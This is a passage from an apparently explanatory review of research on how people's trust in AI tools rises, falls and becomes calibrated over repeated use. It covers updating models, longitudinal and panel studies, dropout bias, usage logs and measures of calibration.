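These studies predict what people say about their trust, whereas *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) modelled whether people would agree with an AI that helped them detect deepfakes, which are images or recordings faked with AI. The AI's advice improved detection equally whether people received it while deciding or after making a first judgement. In the fitted model, people's willingness to agree with the AI depended on a changing level of trust, which in turn depended on how capable they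 expected the AI to be. This supports the idea behind the error-correction rule, that people compare results with expectations. The model also links updated trust to reliance, which the Beta model does not.

### Differences between people

Guo and Yang observed three patterns in how their participants' trust changed. Most participants were "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust moved with the detector's record and then settled. "Disbelievers" rated their trust very low throughout, and the trust of "oscillators" swung widely. Of Chung and Yang's 130 participants, 91 were Bayesian decision makers, 25 were disbelievers and 14 were oscillators. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) also found these three types in a task where each decision followed from the last.

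All three studies sorted people by the same two measures, their average trust and the size of the Beta model's errors, which makes the studies' agreement less impressive. An oscillator is therefore partly defined as someone whose trust the model predicted poorly. The model's typical error for oscillators was .24, about four times its error for the other two types. Oscillators may have been reacting to something the model leaves out, such as how hard each picture was.

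Disbelievers are easier to interpret because they also behaved differently. On 18% of trials, they followed the threat detector without checking, compared with 42% for Bayesian decision makers. Checking took time away from a second task, steering a drifting circle with a joystick. Disbelievers did worse at that task and overall, and were not significantly better at finding threats. Afterwards, they were more confident in their own performance, rating it 5.1 out of 7 compared with 4.1.

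Knowing a person's type before they start would be useful. Chung and Yang measured 28 personal characteristics and found that seven differed between the types, although with 28 comparisons, one or two of those differences could easily be due to chance. They used the seven to predict each person's type with 70% accuracy. Guessing "Bayesian decision maker" every time would have been equally accurate, because 91 of the 130 people were that type, but it would have missed all the disbelievers and oscillators, some of whom the prediction identified.

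In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) sorted people by how their trust responded to good and bad performance. Their 51 participants supervised a simulated team of robots searching for survivors, and reported each rise or fall in trust in steps of five percentage points. The researchers measured performance as the recent rate of finding survivors minus the average rate so far, so a slow spell counted as bad only if the robots had been doing better before. They then fitted an equation like Lee and Moray's, with separate parameters for good and bad spells.

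They describe 59% of people as ambivalent, meaning their trust persisted similarly in good and bad spells. They describe another 33% as pessimistic, quick to lose trust and slow to gain it, and 8% (about four people) as optimistic. The label "pessimistic" may not fit well, because in that group's equation better performance has a negative effect on trust in both good and bad spells. Either these people trusted the robots less for finding survivors faster, which is hard to believe, or they were responding to something other than the finding rate.

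Equations fitted to each person in one session predicted the next session better than a single equation for everyone, judged by the largest error for any participant. The equations for the pessimistic and optimistic groups did better still. Williams and colleagues suggest that the personal equations fitted quirks of the first session that did not recur. But comparing the equations by their largest error is unfair, because the largest error among four people will usually be smaller than the largest among 51, even if the equation is no better.

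### What the models leave out

None of these updating rules includes self-confidence, which affects whether people use a tool even when their trust in it stays the same. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a model by Gao and Lee that adds it. In this model, trust moves a fixed share of the way towards the person's current belief about what the automation can do, and self-confidence moves in the same way towards their belief about what they can do by hand. The person's preference for the automation is their trust minus their self-confidence.

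Suppose Ruth's trust is steady at .70 and her self-confidence is .60, so she prefers to use the assistant. She practises over the weekend and now believes her ability is .90. If her self-confidence closes a fifth of the remaining gap to .90 at each step, it rises to .66 and then to .71. After two steps, she prefers to write the code herself, whereas a model with trust alone would predict that she keeps using the assistant.

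In Guo and Yang's model, every result is either a success or a failure, and the person sees it immediately. The model therefore cannot distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones, although people did in the experiments on error severity. To adapt Lee and Moray's equation for fighter cockpits, Raeth and Reising added danger and a longer memory. They based these additions on their reading of the research and tested the result on imaginary missions, so it is still a proposal about how pilots' trust changes.

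People who stop using a tool also stop seeing its results. Suppose Tom starts with A = 6 and B = 4, counts failures double and gives up on any assistant that he trusts less than .50. If the first two suggestions fail, his trust falls to 6 ÷ 14, or .43, and he quits. Even if the assistant is right 80% of the time, which would eventually have brought his trust to .67, his trust stays at .43 because A and B no longer change. This could not happen in the memory test or in Chung and Yang's experiment, because everyone saw the result of every trial. A model of how trust and use affect each other would also need a rule for when people use the tool.

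The assumption that the tool's reliability stays the same, which Guo and Yang list as a limitation, may be the one least suited to current AI tools. Suppose Ruth has kept an exact tally of 80 successes and 20 failures when the company replaces the model behind her assistant with one that is right only half the time. The success rate in her tally would take another 100 tasks to fall from .80 to .65, halfway to the new reliability. With the error-correction rule and k = .1, her trust would fall that far in about seven tasks on average.

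One way to combine the two is to let old evidence fade. If Ruth multiplies A and B by .95 before adding each new result, with s and f both equal to 1, their total levels off at 20. After that, each result corrects a twentieth of the error, so the Beta model is equivalent to the error-correction rule with k = .05. Her trust would adjust to the change in the assistant's model faster than an exact tally would, but it would never completely settle, even if the assistant stayed the same for years.

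## Trust over days, weeks and months of use

The Beta model predicts that trust changes quickly at first and then settles, but most of the evidence for this comes from single sittings. Over weeks or months, people forget some results, get better at the work themselves and may stop using the tool. The company behind the tool may also change how it works. Few studies have lasted long enough for these changes to matter. As *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out, researchers usually measure trust and reliance immediately after people have used an AI.

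### The first week

In *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (2021), Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues asked 201 people to look for housing on a website in three sessions, two days apart. Each session had two searches, such as finding a studio apartment near a supermarket for at most €750 a month. Only one of the 12 homes on the site met all the requirements, and people earned a small bonus for finding it. They could search by hand or ask an "intelligent system" for a suggestion, which they could check against the listing. Within a session, the system's suggestions were either all right or all wrong. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the eight possible sequences of right and wrong sessions, from right in all three to wrong in all three.

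People rated their trust at the end of each session. Trust fell significantly whenever a bad session followed a good one. A second bad session in a row usually lowered it a little further, but not significantly. When the system was wrong in the first session and right in the other two, trust rose after both the second and third sessions.

Among people whose system was always wrong, the share who asked for a suggestion fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last. Among those whose system was always right, it fell from 77% to 69%. People who saw a suggestion submitted it 62% of the time when it was right and 15% when it was wrong, so many must have checked it. They generally found the right home more often when the system was right. These results link the system's performance to trust, reliance and success, but they don't show whether people who trusted the system more did better.

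Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions are especially important. Their main evidence is that people whose only good session came first had higher trust, averaged over all three sessions, than people whose only good session came last. But this could happen even if the first session had no special influence. Suppose everyone starts at 50 out of 100, and each session moves their trust halfway to 100 if it is good or halfway to 0 if it is bad:

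| Only good session | Trust after session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | 38 | 19 | 44 |
| Last | 25 | 13 | 56 | 31 |

A good first session raises all three trust ratings because some of its effect carries over, while a good last session can raise only the last rating. People whose one good session came first therefore have higher average trust, but they end up with much less trust than people whose good session came last. Among people who had two good sessions, the order of the sessions made no significant difference to average trust.

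*Trust Development and Explainability* (Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues, 2024) reports a seven-day experiment on a single failure in the middle of a week of good performance. Each day, 171 people studied a text about a new technology and took a five-question quiz, earning €0.50 for each right answer. An assistant called PLANT pointed them to the parts of the text most relevant to the quiz. The researchers had chosen these parts but told participants that an AI had. PLANT gave about half of the participants a faulty recommendation on day four.

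Average trust began at about 85 out of 100. On day four, it was 74 among people who got the faulty recommendation and 87 among the rest. By day five, after PLANT had worked properly again, the people who saw the fault had regained much of their lost trust, averaging 85 if they had received an explanation of the fault and 80 if they had not. In the groups with no fault, trust was so high from the start that it had little room to rise.

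Zafari and colleagues conclude that the explanation did not significantly speed up the recovery, because the difference between 85 and 80 could be due to chance. But they had predicted a larger increase in trust from day four to day five, and that increase did differ significantly between the groups. Average trust over both days was almost the same in the two groups, so the group with the explanation must have had lower trust on day four. PLANT notified that group of the malfunction, which may have drawn attention to an error that others overlooked or forgave.

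### Gig drivers and a schedule tool

The stakes were more realistic in *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024), which studied gig drivers who carry passengers or deliver food through apps such as Uber and DoorDash. Their income varies from hour to hour. The researchers gave them a tool that recommended when to work and estimated their earnings. Drivers used it on their real jobs for up to seven days within two weeks. At the end of each day, they rated their trust from 1 to 5 and said how their earnings compared with the estimate. Of the 51 drivers who started, 33 completed all seven days.

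The paper's equation for trust includes a rise of 0.13 points per day, but this applies only to days when drivers felt they had earned less than the estimate. On days when their earnings met or beat it, the rise was only about 0.01 per day. Leaving out the terms for the exact difference in dollars, the equation gives these levels of trust:

| | Day 1 | Day 4 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings met or beat the estimate | 3.71 | 3.75 | 3.78 |
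| Earnings fell short | 3.29 | 3.69 | 4.09 |

On day 1, drivers trusted the tool more if it had not overestimated their earnings, as the loop predicts. By day 7, the equation estimates higher trust among disappointed drivers than among satisfied ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the slower rise among satisfied drivers to their higher starting level, which could explain why the gap closed but not why it reversed. Dropout could explain the reversal. If drivers who lost trust after a bad day tended to quit, the disappointed drivers still answering on day 7 would mostly be those who did not blame the tool. The equation's straight line may also fit the end of the week badly, since so few drivers were left.

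Chen and colleagues also found that drivers were about 21 percentage points more likely to keep up their reliance on the tool from one day to the next when their earnings had met the estimate, even after the analysis controlled for their trust. The trust rating made no detectable difference. Good results therefore seem to have kept drivers using the tool, but not necessarily by raising the trust they reported.

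### Two weeks and repeated sessions

In one experiment in the dissertation *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, people planned deliveries with an AI in four sessions over two weeks while the AI's performance changed. Across the dissertation's studies, trust and reliance were related but changed differently over time, and people did not always adapt well when the AI got better or worse. They also became more tolerant of errors as they got to know an AI, as in the experiment on early and late errors.

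People can also absorb an AI's advice in ways the usual measure of reliance doesn't capture. *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies in which people estimated companies' credit ratings over three sessions, saw an AI's estimate, and could then revise their own. They learned how accurate they and the AI had been. Over the sessions, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's, their accuracy improved and their relative dependence on the advice rose. Most people's final answers still fell between their own first estimate and the AI's.

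Suppose the AI rates a company at 80 in the first session. Ruth's first estimate is 60 and her final answer is 70, so her weight of advice is 0.5. In the third session, the AI rates a similar company at 80, but Ruth now starts at 74 and ends at 77. Her weight of advice is still 0.5, although her answer is now much closer to the AI's. She may have learned how the AI rates companies and started rating them the same way before seeing its advice.

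A simpler explanation is that Ruth got better at rating companies. If the AI is accurate, anyone who learns the task from feedback will come to agree with it, even if they ignore its advice. A group that received feedback but no advice would help separate these explanations.

The user's own skill matters more the longer they use a tool. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* describes research by Riedl and Bogert in which chess players received feedback from an AI and improved or stagnated depending on how they chose to use it. Ruth's programming ability hardly changes during a twenty-minute session, so a study of the loop can treat it as fixed. Over a year, the assistant may make her a better or worse programmer, which would affect her performance, her self-confidence and her reason to rely on the assistant.

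Average trust can also stay almost flat while individuals' trust changes a lot. In the Copilot survey by Shah and colleagues, average trust rose only from 3.08 to 3.15 out of 5 over the ten-day project, although about three-quarters of the students said their own trust had risen or fallen. Among those whose trust had risen during the earlier lecture, 40% said it fell during the project. A demonstration may have led them to expect more than Copilot then delivered in the project. However, these students' reports of change did not always match their ratings.

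### Months at work

The most complete record of trust over several months comes from an electronic invoicing system, not an AI tool. A large German public university replaced its paper invoices with the system in August 2020, and researchers surveyed 313 employees who processed invoices. The four surveys took place about a month before the launch, shortly after employees first used the system, and five and ten months after the launch.

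Trust averaged 3.85 on a scale from 1 to 7 before the launch and rose by about a third of a point after first use. It then changed little until the five-month survey, but rose again by the ten-month survey. The Beta model can explain the early rise and the plateau. It explains the second rise less well, because a long record of experience should make trust harder to change. The university held extra training between the last two surveys, which may have given people a new reason to trust the system. The researchers could not test this because they had no group that missed the training.

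What predicted trust also changed. Before the launch, people with a stronger general tendency to trust technology trusted the system more (a standardised coefficient of .22). After the launch, this link was close to zero, and the employees' opinions of the system itself mattered more:

| Predictor of trust | First use | 5 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency to trust technology | .06 | .06 | .02 |
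| How easy and useful the system is | .64 | .38 | .39 |
| Whether it works reliably | .22 | .30 | not significant |
| Whether its information is believable | not significant | .18 | .25 |

This fits Hoff and Bashir's idea that a person's general tendency to trust matters most before they have used a system. But some of the change may come from the method. Before the launch, employees had no experience of the system to rate, so the analysis could not include such ratings. The later analysis included them among seven other predictors. If trusting people tend to rate a new system as easier to use and more reliable, their general tendency could still affect their trust in the system through those ratings, even as its own coefficient shrank.

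Trust was strongly related to performance in all three surveys after the launch, with coefficients of about .8. However, the researchers measured performance by asking people whether the system improved their work, which is close to asking whether they thought well of it. People also answered the trust and performance questions in the same survey, so the results can't show whether trust or performance came first. The average time to process an invoice, a more objective measure, fell from 10.5 days before the launch to 2.3 days in the first five months after it. Employees had to use the system whether they trusted it or not, so this improvement did not depend on their trusting it enough to choose to use it.

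The researchers measured reliance by how much people had cut back on copying and printing invoices since the launch. People with more trust had cut back more at first use and at five months, but not significantly more at ten months. By then, doing without paper may have become a habit that no longer depended on trust.

The longest experience with an AI tool comes from logistics experts, some of whom had worked with an AI planning system since its introduction several years earlier. In interviews for *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), these experts pointed out the system's flaws but had still come to trust it over time. Frequent attempts to improve the system hindered that trust, because each change made the system harder to understand and control. This is a real example of a problem that the updating models leave out, where a tool's past record becomes less useful for predicting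 what it will do next. The experts also overrode decisions they knew were correct if those decisions would harm their colleagues' well-being, so more trust in the system's accuracy would not have made them rely on it in those cases.

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports that among people who had made chatbots part of their daily lives, appreciation and use surged at the start because they felt able to do much more than before. Later, even serious mistakes by the AI often did not lead them to use it less. The paper contrasts this with Bonnie Muir's view that trust builds up in stages through repeated success and falls after failures. But people can keep using a tool after their trust in it has fallen. If Ruth thinks her assistant saves her ten hours a week and wastes one, she may keep using it after a bad mistake because she still expects to save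 time overall. The study covers people who kept chatbots in their lives, so it offers little evidence about those who stopped after a failure.

Recent surveys suggest that a single trust score can hide opposite trends. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves. Ratings of AI's reliability rose over time, while ratings of its data safety fell from 5.5 in the second wave to 4.9 in the third. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people found a chatbot more competent and useful with each session, whichever version they used. They also felt closer to it, so familiarity may have improved their opinion of its abilities without new evidence of what it could do.

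### The cross-lagged panel model

None of these trends show whether trust and performance affect each other. The usual way to test for influence in both directions is a cross-lagged panel model. A panel is a group of people who answer the same questions several times, and each round of questions is a wave. The model has two equations:

trust now = a × trust last time + b × performance last time + noise

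performance now = c × performance last time + d × trust last time + noise

Here a and c measure how much trust and performance, respectively, carry over from one wave to the next. The cross-lagged coefficients b and d measure the influence of performance on later trust and of trust on later performance. A feedback loop requires both b and d to be nonzero. The first equation resembles Lee and Moray's, but they followed each person through many trials, while a panel study usually follows many people through a few waves.

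Suppose that a is 0.6, b is 0.2, c is 0.5 and d is 0.1, and that all scores are distances from the class average. In the first wave, Ruth's trust is 1 point above average and she finishes 2 tasks more than average. The model predicts these values for the second wave:

trust = 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.0

performance = 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1

If performance had no effect on trust, b would be zero, and the model would predict that Ruth's trust falls to 0.6. Her good work keeps it at 1.0. Her extra point of trust, in turn, raises her performance by only a tenth of a task.

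### How stable differences imitate a loop

The model controls for each person's earlier performance, but one score is an imperfect measure of how well a student usually does. The control therefore only partly removes the differences between stronger and weaker students, and the remaining differences can produce a cross-lagged effect even when trust and performance don't influence each other.

Suppose that trust and performance never affect each other. Skilled students finish more tasks and also get better results from the assistant, so they usually trust it more. To keep the numbers simple, say that each student has one usual level, measured from the class average, for both trust and performance. Each score or rating equals this level plus some random luck, and luck varies as much as the students' usual levels do. A cross-lagged model of such a class would give this equation:

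performance now = ⅓ × performance last time + ⅓ × trust last time

The thirds come from the best guess about a student's usual level. It gives equal weight to the student's score, their trust rating and the class average, which is zero. The equation predicts different results for two students with the same score:

| | Score in wave 1 | Trust in wave 1 | Predicted score in wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
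| Ruth | +3 | +3 | +2 |
| Tom | +3 | 0 | +1 |

Ruth's higher trust is another sign that she is a strong student, while Tom's average trust suggests that his good score was partly luck. A researcher could easily conclude instead that Ruth's trust will help her to finish an extra task. The same error affects the equation for trust, so the model would show a two-way loop between trust and performance that does not exist.

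The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model avoids this problem. It estimates each person's usual levels of trust and performance, called random intercepts, from all the waves. The two equations then apply only to how far a person is above or below those levels. A researcher can then test whether Ruth does better than usual after a wave in which she trusted the assistant more than usual. In the invented class, a lucky score in one wave doesn't predict luck in the next, so both cross-lagged coefficients would be zero. Usami (2022) explains the model in detail in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*.

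This takes at least three waves and a fairly large sample. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), a study of how people's relationship with an AI develops, had only 24 participants. It used a simpler method that gives each person a fixed level, and noted that random intercepts would require more people. Subtracting each person's average from their ratings can mislead when there are few waves. With two sessions, the deviations are always equal and opposite, as when Ruth's ratings of 6 and 7 became −0.5 and +0.5. If her first rating is above her average, her second must be below it, whatever she thinks of the assistant.

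Like subtracting averages, random intercepts remove only differences that stay constant. If some students get a better version of the assistant halfway through a study, their trust might rise straight away and their scores a few weeks later, as they learn to use it. A researcher using the model could then wrongly conclude that trust improved their performance. A survey every two months will also miss the effect of a bad result on trust if it lasts only a day, as it mostly did in the PLANT experiment.

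### The virtual-assistant panel

Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2024) used the random-intercept model in *Persuasion at First Sight?*, a study of a virtual assistant that recommended recipes by text. They invited people to talk to it once a day for 15 weekdays. On days 5, 10 and 15, the assistant also recommended a brand of lemonade, and participants rated their trust in it, their opinion of the brand and how likely they were to consider buying the lemonade. The final sample had 242 people.

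Average trust barely changed across the three waves, at 4.76, 4.74 and 4.81 out of 7. In each wave, people who trusted the assistant more also liked the brand more, with correlations from .37 to .53. In the random-intercept model, trust predicted later liking of the brand only between the second and third waves. People who trusted the assistant more than they usually did in the second wave liked the brand more than they usually did in the third, with a coefficient of 0.34. Trust did not predict later interest in buying the lemonade, and brand opinions did not predict later trust.

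The models for brand opinions and interest in buying each had 12 cross-lagged paths, so about one of the 24 would be expected to be significant by chance. The p-value for the brand opinion result was below the usual threshold (p = .002), but the result would be more convincing if it had appeared in both intervals.

The study also tested whether trust affected how often people used the assistant, and found no effect in either direction. But participants received a bonus for completing at least 80% of the daily conversations, and they averaged more than 4.6 of a possible 5 conversations between waves. Almost everyone used the assistant almost every day, so there was little variation in use for trust to explain.

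The study tests only whether trust in an assistant can spread to something it recommends, because liking a lemonade is not task performance. No published study appears to have run the random-intercept test on people's trust in an AI tool and their performance with it. *Tailored to you* leaves cross-lagged models to future research on whether people's changing views of a chatbot affect how they behave towards it. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) covers a similar subject, with a model that links the AI's performance, the person's trust and their reliance from one moment to the next. However, it defines trust as the person's estimate of the AI's chance of success, and the links are based on earlier research and the researchers' intuition.

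*From Creepiness to Delegation* (Ehrhardt, 2026) presents a six-wave panel that may provide some of the missing evidence. The panel followed Americans' trust in their favourite AI from late 2024 to mid-2025, with about two months between waves. The analysis tests whether a person's trust changes after they find the AI more useful or creepier than usual, and whether changes in trust lead them to delegate more. It also tests for a negativity bias. The published abstract describes these tests but gives no results. The panel measures perceived usefulness, not how well people do at a task, so it covers only part of the loop between performance and trust.

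Asking people about their "favourite" AI can also hide a loss of trust. If someone loses trust in one chatbot after a failure and switches to another, their next answer may be about the new one. Their trust would then appear to have recovered, or never to have fallen.

### People who drop out

People who lose trust in a tool can stop using it, and people who stop using it often leave the study. Suppose that five people rate their trust at 8 and five rate it at 4, for an average of 6. If three of the people who gave a 4 leave and the other ratings stay the same, the average rises to 6.9. A researcher who looked only at the averages would think that experience had increased trust.

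Most of the long studies lost a large share of their participants:

| Study | Started | Finished | Share who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| House search, one week | 255 | 203 | 80% |
| Gig drivers, seven days of use | 51 | 33 | 65% |
| Recipe assistant, three weeks | 402 | 246 | 61% |
| Favourite AI, six waves | 1,007 | 434 | 43% |
| PLANT pilot, seven weeks | 75 | 13 | 17% |

After the pilot, Zafari and colleagues shortened their study from seven weeks to seven days and replaced a prize draw with payments based partly on quiz scores. These changes show why long studies are rare. Payment keeps people in a study, but it can also keep them using a tool they would otherwise abandon, as may have happened with the recipe assistant.

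Dropout can also hide the effect of trust on reliance. People who lose trust and stop using a tool show this effect most clearly. If they disappear from the data, the remaining users will differ less in both trust and reliance, and the link between the two will look weaker. Tolmeijer and colleagues had a similar problem even among people who finished. They had to exclude 26 participants from the trust analysis because those people had never asked the system for help, so their ratings of it would have been meaningless.

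Dropout can distort comparisons between versions of a tool, and it may have done so in the study of gig drivers. Drivers who saw separate earnings estimates for each day, or a range of estimates with cautious wording, reported the lowest trust but kept relying on the tool more than drivers who saw a single weekly figure. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is partly survivorship bias, because some drivers with the weekly figure may have quit instead of reporting low trust, which would have left their group's average trust too high. Quitting would also have lowered that group's reliance score, because the study counted a missed survey as reduced reliance.

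People who drop out of a study may still be using the tool. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 108 no longer used chatbots. The researchers kept these people in the analysis with their use recorded as zero, and found similar results without them. They also used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of answering the second survey and adjusts the results for differences between those who did and those who didn't. The study was about well-being, but the same approach would suit research on trust because it includes at least some of the people who stopped using the tool.

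Statistical methods cannot fully make up for the missing answers. In the invoice study, nearly 47% of the values were missing, and the researchers used a method that draws on whatever answers each person gave. They found no significant differences in age, general trust in technology or several other traits between people with and without missing data. But if someone skipped the ten-month survey because they had become fed up with the system since the previous one, the researchers could not tell that from the person's earlier answers.

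### Usage logs

Companies can avoid survey dropout by looking at how people use their tools. The best-known example comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent carry out every action without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. Anthropic interprets the gradual shift as a sign that trust builds steadily (*measuring ai agent autonomy in practice*, 2026, as reposted by The Greek Courier). It adds that the agent asked for approval of each action by default, so some users may have changed the settings to suit themselves once they knew the product.

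The rise could also come from careful users leaving. Suppose that two of ten new users approve everything automatically and the other eight check each action. If four of the careful users stop using the agent, the share of automatic approvers goes from 20% to 33%, even though nobody has changed how they work. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to follow the same users from their first session and compare those who stayed with those who left.

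Even a real change in how often one person approves requests need not reflect a change in trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests and that checking them can become a habit. A user might click "approve" without reading because they trust the agent, because most requests are harmless, or because they are tired of being asked. Several plans now run the agent in an automatic mode by default, so a new user may give it a lot of freedom without deciding to.

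Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. When a session ran into trouble, people who seemed to be novices at the task gave up without any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. If novices also come back less often after giving up, they would miss later successes that might have raised their trust. The analysis can't show whether they do, because the sessions came from about 235,000 people, fewer than two each on average.

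## Whether experience brings trust into line with reliability

Even after a hundred tasks, a person's trust in an AI tool may have settled at the wrong level. Experience improves calibration only if it moves trust closer to the tool's reliability. Suppose Ruth and Tom use the same coding assistant, which is right 80% of the time, and each estimates how often it is right. Over a month, Ruth's estimate rises from 60% to 75% and Tom's from 85% to 100%. Both estimates increase by 15 points, but Ruth's error shrinks from 20 points to 5, while Tom's grows from 5 to 20.

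### Measuring calibration

Ruth's estimate is a percentage, so she can compare it directly with the assistant's success rate. She can't do this with a trust rating, because rating her trust at 7 out of 10 doesn't mean she thinks 70% of the suggestions work. Her rating may take into account that her tests catch most mistakes, while an autopilot that was right 70% of the time would deserve a rating close to zero.

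Researchers sometimes compare trust scores directly with an AI's reliability. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI that looks for skin cancer in images of moles. At the end, trust averaged 3.89 on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.72 if the lowest possible answer counts as zero, but 0.78 if the score is divided by five. The researchers also had to choose a measure of reliability. An AI's accuracy is the share of all images it gets right, while its recall is the share of cancers it finds. Trust on this questionnaire was statistically indistinguishable from recall in four of the five groups, but from the accuracy people had experienced in only one. Ventura and colleagues warn that such matches may be due to chance.

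It is better to ask people for a number that can be right or wrong. In their debugging experiment, He and colleagues asked how many of the last ten pieces of AI advice had been correct, and compared the answer with the true number:

miscalibration = |estimated number right − actual number right|

If the AI was right 7 times, Ruth's guess of 9 and Tom's guess of 5 both have an absolute error of 2. Their signed errors, +2 and −2, would show that Ruth overtrusts the AI and Tom undertrusts it. But the signed errors average zero, which would make the pair look perfectly calibrated, so a study needs both measures.

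A second score measures resolution, or whether trust changes as much as reliability does. If an assistant's reliability rises from 50% to 90% and Ruth's estimate of it rises from 60% to 70%, her estimate has risen a quarter as much as it should have. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) write in their review, *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, that people notice moderate and large differences in reliability but are fairly insensitive to small ones.

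The third approach is to measure how people respond to right and wrong advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, which is r1 in the earlier formula. It also measures how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong, which is 1 − r2.

*What Else Do I Need to Know?* (2023) uses simpler measures, the rates at which people agree with correct and incorrect predictions. These rates can make people who ignore the AI look like excellent judges of its advice. Someone who answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly without looking at the AI's answers will agree with about 80% of its correct predictions and 20% of its incorrect ones. Recording people's answers before they see the AI's avoids this problem.

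Asking people how well their trust matches an AI tool's performance does not work as a measure of calibration. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 people in South Korea about an AI system they had used. People who trusted their system more were also more likely to think that their trust matched its performance (standardised coefficient .631). But Rehman did not measure any system's performance, and warns that this self-assessment may differ from actual calibration. Almost anyone would say their trust is about right, because people who thought they trusted a tool too much would presumably trust it less.

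Asking people how accurate a prediction is can end up measuring how much they trust it. Ventura and colleagues asked people to rate how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was, and the three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations from .87 to .93. Asking people how often errors occurred may work better. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues with human advisers, people's estimates of how often an adviser had been wrong correlated with the adviser's record, but their ratings of the adviser's reliability did not.

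### The case that experience calibrates trust

According to Lucas and colleagues, people commonly assume that a machine is perfect until they have seen it work, so they trust it too much at first. Their trust drops when they notice errors. It may then match the machine's ability, or it may fall too low and gradually recover as the machine performs well. Lucas and colleagues add that trust sometimes falls so far that it never recovers. *Multi-device trust transfer* gives a simpler account, in which a person who repeats a task with a system comes to trust it about as much as its ability warrants.

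In the memory test, people ended up trusting the more reliable aids more, which supports part of this account. But they learned the outcome of every choice. Also, some people, such as the university employees with the new invoicing system, don't start with high expectations.

Trust can settle while part of a person's knowledge of a system gets worse. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 15 drivers who used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The drivers read the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off after the fifth, and never fell substantially. But they forgot limits of the system that they had read about and never met on the road. Their trust may have suited that route but been too high for a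 road where one of those limits mattered.

de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, offer a more detailed theory of how trust might become calibrated over months or years. In their theory, a person predicts how well a robot will do, sees what it does and corrects the prediction. Repeating this should make the errors in their predictions smaller. This resembles the error-correction rule, but the theory adds a store of goodwill, called relationship equity, that builds up or runs down as the two work together. After many good experiences, a person may barely react to a failure, whereas someone with a history of bad ones may react strongly even to a small failure.

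The robot can also help bring trust into line with its reliability. If it detects that a person expects too much, it can lower their expectations before it fails, which de Visser and colleagues call trust dampening. If the person expects too little, it can try to repair their trust, for example with an apology or an explanation.

De Visser and colleagues' theory concerns future robots with human-like social abilities, and they present it as a set of propositions to test. They deliberately leave open how to measure trust, so anyone testing the theory must choose a measure, and different measures may give different answers. Goodwill could also interfere with calibration. If Ruth's assistant gets worse after a good year, her goodwill may lead her to dismiss the first failures as bad luck. The theory also depends on people finding out how well the robot did and weighing successes and failures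 fairly, since extra weight on failures leads to lasting undertrust in the Beta model.

### When reliability changes and trust does not

In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) changed an aid's reliability while people were using it. The 80 people in the analysis judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, when the ratio was 51 to 49. They gave a first answer, saw the aid's recommendation and gave a final answer. For half of them, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over six blocks of 50 images. For the other half, it fell from 100% to 50%. Both groups rated their trust after every ten images.

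One group started with a perfect aid and the other with one no better than chance. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups or change significantly as the aids got better or worse. Holland and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues with similar changes in reliability. In that experiment, trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving.

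Reliance followed reliability, but only loosely. When people disagreed with the aid, they switched to its answer about 2 percentage points more often with each block in the improving group and about 3 points less often in the other group. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was. From the first block to the last, reliance therefore changed by roughly 10 to 15 points while reliability changed by 50.

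People could produce this pattern without learning anything about the aid. For example, a person who is right 70% of the time alone might feel less sure of their wrong answers. When the aid disagrees with them, they might therefore switch 60% of the time if their first answer was wrong and 40% if it was right. With the coin-toss aid, their first answer is wrong in 30% of disagreements, so they switch in 46% of them. With the perfect aid, their first answer is wrong in every disagreement, so they switch in 60%, and their reliance rises by 14 points. Holland and colleagues did not separate switches away from right answers from switches away from wrong ones, so their results don't rule this out.

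Final accuracy also rose and fell with the aid's reliability. But this would happen even if people followed the aid equally often regardless of its reliability, because following a more reliable aid leads to more correct answers.

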